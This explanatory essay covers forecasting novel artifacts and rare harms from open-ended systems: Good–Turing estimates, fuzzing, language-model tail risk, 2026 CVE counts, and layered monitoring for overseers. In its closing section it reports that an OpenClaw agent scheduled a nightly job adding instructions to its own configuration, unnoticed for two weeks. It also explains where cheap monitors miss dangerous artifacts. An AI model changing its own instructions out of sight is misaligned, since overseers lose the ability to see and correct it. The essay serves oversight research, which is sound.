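An observer can sometimes estimate how often new kinds of artifact will appear without knowing what they will be. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next artifact is of a new kind is

$$\frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{number of artifacts seen}}$$

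If 1,000 artifacts include 50 kinds that appear only once, the chance that the next artifact is of a new kind is about 5%. This is because 50 of the 1,000 artifacts, or 5%, would each have been of a new kind to someone who had seen the other 999. If another 25 kinds appear exactly twice, the estimate has a typical error of about one percentage point.

Small samples give less reliable estimates. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question about oil producers 15 times. Three answers appear only once, so the estimate is 20%, close to the 21% assumed in the example. If one of the other answers had matched one of those three, the estimate would have been 13%.

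A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimator, predicts how many new kinds will appear in a longer run. In the example with 1,000 artifacts, it predicts just under five in the next hundred. Vipulanandan and colleagues explain that it works well until the sample has doubled and can then become unstable. The instability arises because the formula multiplies the number of kinds seen k times by the kth power of the ratio of the forecast's length to the record's. For a forecast three times as long as the record, it multiplies the number of kinds seen ten times by 59,049. A regulator forecasting a year of novelty this way therefore needs about a year of records.

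These methods assume that each artifact is an independent draw from the same distribution. Artifacts produced this way, such as television static, are never open-ended. In an open-ended system, the assumption can still hold for the kinds of artifact produced, as long as only the details within each kind change over time. The rates at which those kinds appear could be one example of the "higher-level regularities" of Ecoffet and colleagues.

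Software testers have used the Good–Turing estimate on a source that isn't quite stable. A fuzzer tries huge numbers of inputs on other software to make it fail. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each kind of program behaviour as a species. If no input has yet exposed a security flaw, the first to do so would be a new species, so the estimated chance of finding a new species is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a flaw. Böhme tested this with AFL, a fuzzer that adapts its inputs to what it has already found, in runs totalling 8.2 months on six programs. The estimates became more accurate as the inputs accumulated, despite the adaptation.

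The estimate still applies only to that source. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes using it to certify software, but limits the assurance to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. The estimate can also be too imprecise for very rare events. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no method can estimate the unseen probability accurately relative to its size for every possible source. An error of one percentage point hardly matters if the true probability is 5%, but it matters a great deal if the true probability is one in a million and the event is a disaster.

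Forecasts of rare harm from language models similarly assume that future queries will resemble the ones tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to each of a set of test queries. If a share F of queries stay below some danger threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − F<sup>n</sup>. If one query in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, that chance is about 10% for 1,000 queries and 63% for 10,000. This can be calculated without knowing which queries those will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) suggests repeating such forecasts during deployment, so that they depend less on old queries.

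### A year of software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue is a public list of software flaws. Nobody can describe next year's flaws in advance, but the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecasts how many there will be. Its range for 2025 was 41,000 to 50,000, and DIGIT.FYI reports that the actual number was near the top of that range. For 2026, its median forecast was 59,427, with a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026).

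The forecast was too low because the source changed. In May, Gamblin (2026, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*) found that the count was running 46% above a February model based on data from 2024 and 2025. Most of the excess came from GitHub and VulnCheck, which had begun to catalogue many more flaws. Gamblin's revised model predicted 5,499 for August, but Google's researchers counted 10,740 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). By November, a VulnCheck researcher was attributing most of the new entries to people using AI to search for flaws.

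The harm was steadier by some measures. Gamblin found that less than 1% of the entries added by GitHub and VulnCheck needed urgent action, and Cornelißen reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. In *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, Hinton (2026) reports that researchers at Cisco Talos found that published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to a US government list of exploited flaws rose by 37%. That would mean the exploited share fell by about a third, but this may overstate the fall because attackers have had less time to exploit the newest flaws.

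But a steady share of a growing total still means more harm. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Epoch AI (2026) found that 21 major organisations published about 2,500 high- or critical-severity flaws in July, roughly five times the monthly record before April. An observer who measures harm by severity would conclude that it rose faster than the number of flaws, while one who measures it by exploitation would conclude that it rose no faster. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends that security teams also consider which of their own systems are exposed and what an attack would cost the business, so two companies could reasonably disagree about how harmful the same flaw is.

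### Why open-endedness requires some human understanding

All these estimates depend on people recognising harm after it happens. If they miss half the harmful artifacts, their estimate of the harm rate will be half the true figure, and more data won't correct this error.

Hughes and colleagues warn that a system may be unsafe once its artifacts are too complex for people to learn from. Such a system is also no longer open-ended for those people, just as AlphaZero is not open-ended for the average Go player. A system that is open-ended for human observers must therefore produce artifacts they can still learn something from.

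Learnability is a weak safeguard, since a system doesn't stop running when it stops meeting the definition of open-endedness. It could be most dangerous when people can no longer learn from it. Learnability also applies only to the chosen loss. Someone who watches the steady counter keeps improving their forecasts of its position, but those forecasts don't help them predict which artifacts will do harm.

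People may also learn too slowly. Suppose a counter advances 1,000 positions a day and a person reads ten of them a day, in order. Their expected error on the latest position is 990 after one day and 99,000 after a hundred, even though both conditions hold and the person never stops learning. They could skip to the counter's latest position, but skipping is harder when later artifacts build on earlier ones. In physics, for example, Hughes and colleagues note that a student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics even more surprising.

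Hughes and colleagues suggest automating explanations of how these systems behave, or designing systems whose goal is to teach people. They also want systems to alert people to unexpected and potentially important artifacts, which would help a slow reader decide what to read first.

### What a useful forecaster must offer

A stronger forecaster helps overseers only if its forecasts arrive early enough for the overseers to act. Sheth and colleagues propose simulating a system's possible futures, but the simulation must run faster than the system to get ahead of it. After 30 days, a simulation that runs twice as fast has covered 60 days, so it is 30 days ahead. Even a monitor that only reports what has already happened must be quick. In another case from Sheth and colleagues, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration, and people noticed the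 change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

The forecasts must also be affordable. Sheth and colleagues suggest layers of oversight, in which cheap monitors check everything and pass suspicious cases to more expensive ones. Suppose that a system produces 1,000 artifacts a day, and that a quick check costs $0.10 and a thorough one $100. Checking everything thoroughly costs $100,000 a day. Checking everything quickly and the most suspicious 2% thoroughly costs $2,100. But if the quick check fails to flag one dangerous artifact in ten, even a perfect thorough check won't catch those artifacts.

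Finally, weaker observers need a way to check the forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 artifacts a 2% chance of doing harm, about 20 should do harm, and 40 would be strong evidence that the forecaster is wrong. A forecaster could pass this test by quoting the average rate every time, so observers should also check whether the artifacts it rates as riskier do harm more often.

A track record is much less useful for rare disasters. Even if the true rate were 0.3%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no disasters in 1,000 artifacts, so a clean record of that length can't confirm that the rate is one in a million. Overseers then need evidence about particular artifacts. Someone who couldn't have found a flaw in a program can still run an input that triggers it and watch the program fail. Böhme points out that such an input proves the flaw exists, but failing to find one doesn't prove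 the program is safe. Overseers can therefore check a stronger forecaster's warnings more easily than its reassurances.
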